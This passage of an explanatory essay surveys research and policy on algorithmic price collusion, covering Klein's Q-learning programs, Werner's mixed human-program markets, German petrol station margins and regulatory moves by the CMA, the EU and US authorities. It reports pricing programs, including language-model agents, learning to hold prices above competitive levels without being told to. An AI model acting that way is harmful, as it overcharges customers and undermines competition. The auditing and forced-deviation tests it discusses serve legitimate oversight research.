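Real competitors may not use the same software, and some may use none. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, tested markets that mix Q-learning programs and people. Two or three firms sell an identical product to 60 simulated customers, who buy from the cheapest firm and pay up to 4. Firms choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. Werner treats 1 as the competitive price, and a cartel would charge 4.

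He trained the programs against each other and picked one that earned high profits and was hard for opponents to exploit. It stopped learning before it played against people. The experiment had 313 participants, some of whom made no decisions and received the profits that the program earned. This kept the other players from treating the program differently on the grounds that no person would gain from its profits. Each game had a 5 per cent chance of ending after every round.

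In markets with two firms, prices were about the same when a person and a program set them as when two people did, but higher when two programs did. With three firms, a single program made the market more competitive than one with only people. Prices could rise above the human level when two or three of the firms used programs, especially if the people were inexperienced. The most successful programs had learned a win-stay lose-shift strategy.

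These results give Klein's concern some support, since two programs colluded more than two people did. They also support the critics' point about identical software, because a program's advantage disappeared when its only rival was a person. Werner's programs had also trained in an exact copy of the market they later entered, which a real firm could not arrange.

Klein was cautious about extending his result to other kinds of agent. He pointed out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning came in single-player games or in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players can't benefit from cooperating. He cited Crandall and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that advanced learning programs can cooperate with each other and with people in very simple repeated games. But those programs could send each other signals, which competition law might treat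 as illegal communication. Klein also thought it unclear whether the result would hold in a market.

Pricing agents built on large language models avoid the objection about learning time because they do not start from an empty table. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that such agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions substantially affected how high prices went. Klein's programs receive no written instructions, so this effect has no counterpart in his experiment.

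## What Klein wants from competition law

Klein wrote in 2020 that immediate alarm about self-learning algorithms would be overblown, but he did not think competition law could ignore them. In *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion*, he answered two common arguments for ignoring them: that there are hardly any cases, and that existing law can deal with any that arise.

### The missing cases

In the best-known case, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the agreement. The US Department of Justice charged a former executive, Topkins, with price fixing in 2015, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British regulator, took action the following year. The software only followed simple pricing rules, so the collusion was entirely between people. The evidence came from the sellers' emails.

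Klein found few other examples. In the 2016 Eturas case, a travel platform had restricted the discounts that travel agencies could offer, and an algorithm played only a vague part. A 2018 allegation that the consultancy Accenture had supplied carmakers with software to coordinate spare-part prices remained unproven. The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, who gave Klein comments on his article, concluded from this sort of record that algorithmic collusion was "fundamentally unimportant" for competition law. No authority had published an estimate of how common it was, and it hardly ever appeared in court.

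Klein accepted the facts but not the conclusion. Collusion can be very profitable and software makes it easy, so he found it almost suspicious that the poster sellers' case was nearly the only one. Other firms may be better at avoiding detection. They may also use software to maintain a tacit understanding, which is generally legal and so would not lead to a case. Klein quoted an advertisement in which RepricerExpress, which sells pricing software to online sellers, promoted features that help them "detect and avoid a price war". Sellers may lawfully want to avoid price wars, but customers benefit from them.

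The lack of cases could mean either that algorithmic collusion is well hidden or that it is rare. Klein's reply therefore shows only that Schrepel's conclusion does not follow. An authority with a limited budget could still reasonably prefer to pursue the ordinary cartels it knows about.

### A guy named Bob

In 2017, Maureen Ohlhausen, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, suggested testing whether an algorithm's conduct is legal by replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". Under her test, anything the law forbids Bob to do is also illegal for an algorithm.

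The test works well for the posters, because two sellers who agreed on prices and each told an employee called Bob to match the other would plainly have broken the law. Under the same test, Klein's programs have clearly done nothing illegal, because Bob would be free to watch a competitor's prices, work out by himself that his price cuts lead the competitor to cut too, and stop cutting.

Klein thinks this misses how software changes the situation. Even in the poster case, the software seems to have sustained an agreement that would otherwise have been very hard to keep. As such software spreads, managers will need to write fewer incriminating emails, so prosecutors will have less evidence to find.

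Klein's main objection is that the law's reason for letting Bob off may not apply to algorithms. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, explained in a 1988 appeals court ruling that tacit collusion is undesirable but that courts have no workable remedy for it, since a judge can hardly order a firm to set its prices without considering how its competitors will react. Klein argues, following Harrington, that a judge might be able to give such an order about an algorithm, because an expert can in principle look inside it and see how it responds to each price.

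This does not completely remove Breyer's difficulty. A program that ignored its competitors would also fail to respond when one of them offered customers a better deal. A court would have to forbid some responses and allow others, and Klein does not say which.

### Evidence from petrol stations

Klein draws three policy conclusions in the published paper. The first is that authorities should find out which pricing algorithms firms use and what effect they have. He suggests market investigations, in which an authority examines a whole market without first having to accuse a particular firm. In the article for lawyers, he also called for more prosecutions of explicit collusion and more academic research. He acknowledged that the studies might show that some algorithms are good for competition.

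His strongest evidence came from German petrol stations. In 2017 the Danish company a2i Systems began offering them self-learning pricing software. By mid-2018 about 30 per cent of stations used automated pricing, according to Oxera's *The risks of using algorithms in business* (2020), which lists Klein as a contact. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied what happened to the stations' margins. They had no list of which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

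In the 2020 version of their study, adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent on average, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted it and did not change if only one did. If the software had merely been better at judging what customers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, as one might expect if the programs had to learn to keep prices high. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2024.

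Klein thought these results supported the concern about self-learning algorithms, but noted that it was still unclear what kind of algorithms firms were using. Assad and her co-authors observed prices, not the programs' strategies, so they could not force a price cut and watch the response. Competing stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier. Klein cited a theoretical paper by Harrington in which a supplier designs its program to account for possibly facing a copy of itself, which raises prices. If that happened in Germany, prices rose because of shared software rather than because two programs independently learned to collude.

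Klein hoped a new European power would help settle such questions. In 2020 the European Commission was consulting on a "new competition tool" for investigating whole markets, and it named tacit collusion through algorithms as a possible subject. The tool never became a separate law, but the Commission included parts of it in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Market investigations under that act mainly concern which platforms and services it should cover and whether platforms comply, so they would not cover two petrol stations.

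Britain already had a power closer to what Klein wanted. The CMA's statement *AI and collusion* (March 2026), which cites Klein's paper, notes that the regulator may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation. It would not have to establish whether the firms had reached an understanding, or whether it was tacit or explicit. The statement covers algorithms that learn to coordinate by themselves as well as shared software, but it describes research on the subject as in its early days, with no overall consensus.

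### Rules about what a program may do

Klein also concludes that regulators should consider narrow rules. He opposes a general ban on pricing algorithms because they can also help competition, for example by making it cheaper to adjust prices and manage stock. For the same reason, he thinks it would be a mistake to treat algorithmic pricing as illegal without proof of harm, or to regulate it in every sector at once. He discusses two possible restrictions and doubts that either would work everywhere.

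One rule would require competing firms to change their prices at exactly the same time. In Klein's market, this would prevent collusion as long as the programs were also unable to use past prices, since neither could then respond to the other. The second condition is essential because the programs of Calvano and colleagues set prices simultaneously and still punished price cuts, using the previous period's prices. Outside a simulation, sellers use their past prices to learn what customers will pay, and a ban would make this harder. A shop would also have to wait until the next permitted time to change its prices in response to a sudden rush of customers. Klein asks whether the loss of efficiency would be too great, but he does not estimate it.

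The other restriction would stop programs from using competitors' prices. A program must detect a price cut to punish it, so this would also prevent collusion in Klein's market. But he warns that it could raise prices where firms use static optimisation algorithms, which can drift towards supra-competitive prices when they ignore competitors.

Even with Q-learning, taking away the information does not guarantee low prices. Klein cites a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which the programs had no memory, so they could not punish each other, but still reached supra-competitive results. Some of Siegieda's runs with one memoryless program also settled at high prices. The restriction would also prevent a shop from matching a cheaper competitor, which is one of the main ways competition lowers prices.

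Klein mentions several ways to change the market instead of the pricing algorithm. A platform could steer customers towards sellers that cut their prices, which would make undercutting more rewarding. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who simulated algorithms in an energy market, suggested dividing decisions among more firms or adding a program that aims to benefit consumers. Klein recommends further research into these options but does not endorse any of them.

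### Testing the program

Klein's third and most ambitious conclusion is that competition authorities could look for collusion in a pricing algorithm's strategy. He describes collusion between people as a process with three stages: competitors communicate, they adopt strategies that support high prices, and prices rise. Competition law concentrates on the first stage because the others are hard to prove. The strategies exist only in managers' heads, and prices may have risen because of costs or demand. With self-learning algorithms there is no communication to find, but an authority could inspect the strategy by auditing the program or running a forced-deviation test like the one in Klein's experiment.

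Oxera's article quotes a similar proposal by John Moore, Etienne Pfister and Henri Piffaut, the last two of them senior officials at the French competition authority. They suggested that firms could be required to test their algorithms before using them and monitor the effects afterwards. Klein sees a wider principle here. A firm has to specify a decision much more precisely for an algorithm than for an employee, and outsiders can examine that specification for discrimination as well as collusion. He admits that the big challenge is to turn this principle into practical policy.

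Klein's programs are unusually easy to examine because each one's strategy is a table with 49 entries. A neural network has no such table, so a tester would have to infer its strategy from many responses, and a program that is still learning may respond differently a month later. Responding to a rival's price cut with another cut also does not by itself prove collusion, since a shop in a competitive market may lower its price when its neighbour does. The critics of Calvano and colleagues showed that a brief price war can follow a forced cut even when the programs have not reached a collusive equilibrium. An authority would at least need to check whether the forced cut was unprofitable and whether prices later recovered, and it might need both firms' programs to check this.

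When algorithms learn to collude on their own, the firms have not agreed on anything, so under current law, proof that a program punishes price cuts would not by itself prove an infringement. In these cases, Klein's test would be useful mainly in a market investigation or after a change in the law.

Britain has come closest to adopting such tests. The CMA can already require firms to test or demonstrate their algorithms, but only in its work on digital markets. *Refining our competition regime*, a UK government consultation document of January 2026, proposed extending this power to ordinary competition and consumer cases. The CMA could then require a firm to produce simulated results, change its usual conduct temporarily or run a specified test while the regulator's experts watched. This power would cover a forced price cut. The government argued, much as Klein does, that written answers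 are sometimes not enough to reveal what an algorithm does.

The CMA supported most of the package in its response to the document, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*. But in May the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright noted in *Pushing ahead* that the government's summary of its Competition Reform Bill did not mention the new powers, although the summary did not cover every proposal. In June a CMA official, Eve Meurgey, still described them as a possibility, according to the Competition Law Association's *When Codes Collude* (2026), a record of a panel discussion. At the end of October the UK government was still analysing the responses. No authority appears to have announced a forced-deviation test in a competition case.

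For now, the CMA mostly leaves testing to the firms. It advises them to audit their data and methods where necessary and, if they use language models, to try different prompts and consider instructions that forbid collusion. At the June panel, Nissim Massarano of the law firm Clifford Chance also favoured testing algorithms for collusive outcomes, but he was sceptical of any legal duty to build compliance into the code, because of the cost and because many models are hard to interpret.

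### Cases about shared software and data

Oxera gave one reason to expect few cases against self-learning algorithms. Its article distinguishes four forms of collusion: an explicit agreement that software carries out, coordination through a shared supplier, a tacit understanding between firms that use software, and collusion that algorithms learn on their own. The forms that are easiest to achieve are generally also the easiest to prosecute. A cartel of poster sellers needs only simple software but leaves emails as evidence, whereas collusion that algorithms learn on their own leaves no such evidence but is much harder to achieve. Oxera thought this might give authorities some comfort, but warned that better technology could make the last forms on this list more feasible.

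The cases known by late 2026 fit this pattern. In February the CMA opened an investigation into the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott and the data company CoStar. It suspects the hotels of sharing competitively sensitive information through STR, CoStar's data analytics tool, rather than of using a program that learned to collude. According to the official case page, *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), the CMA scheduled the first round of information gathering to last until August and had not decided whether there was enough evidence to bring charges.

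The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in March 2026 that European Commission officials had confirmed several investigations into algorithmic pricing and that the Commission was preparing a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion. The investigations are confidential, so it is unclear whether any involve self-learning algorithms. Germany's competition authority prohibited a large online platform from using an algorithm to influence independent sellers' prices, but it treated this as an abuse of dominance, not as collusion.

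In the United States, the most prominent case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Department of Justice sued the company in 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old.

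New York and California passed laws on the same problem in 2025. New York's restricts software that coordinates rents between landlords. California's covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data, but it applies only if there is an agreement between firms or pressure on a firm to follow the algorithm's recommendation. Neither law would cover two sellers who each trained their own program on publicly visible prices and never agreed on anything, even if the programs learned to collude as Klein's did.
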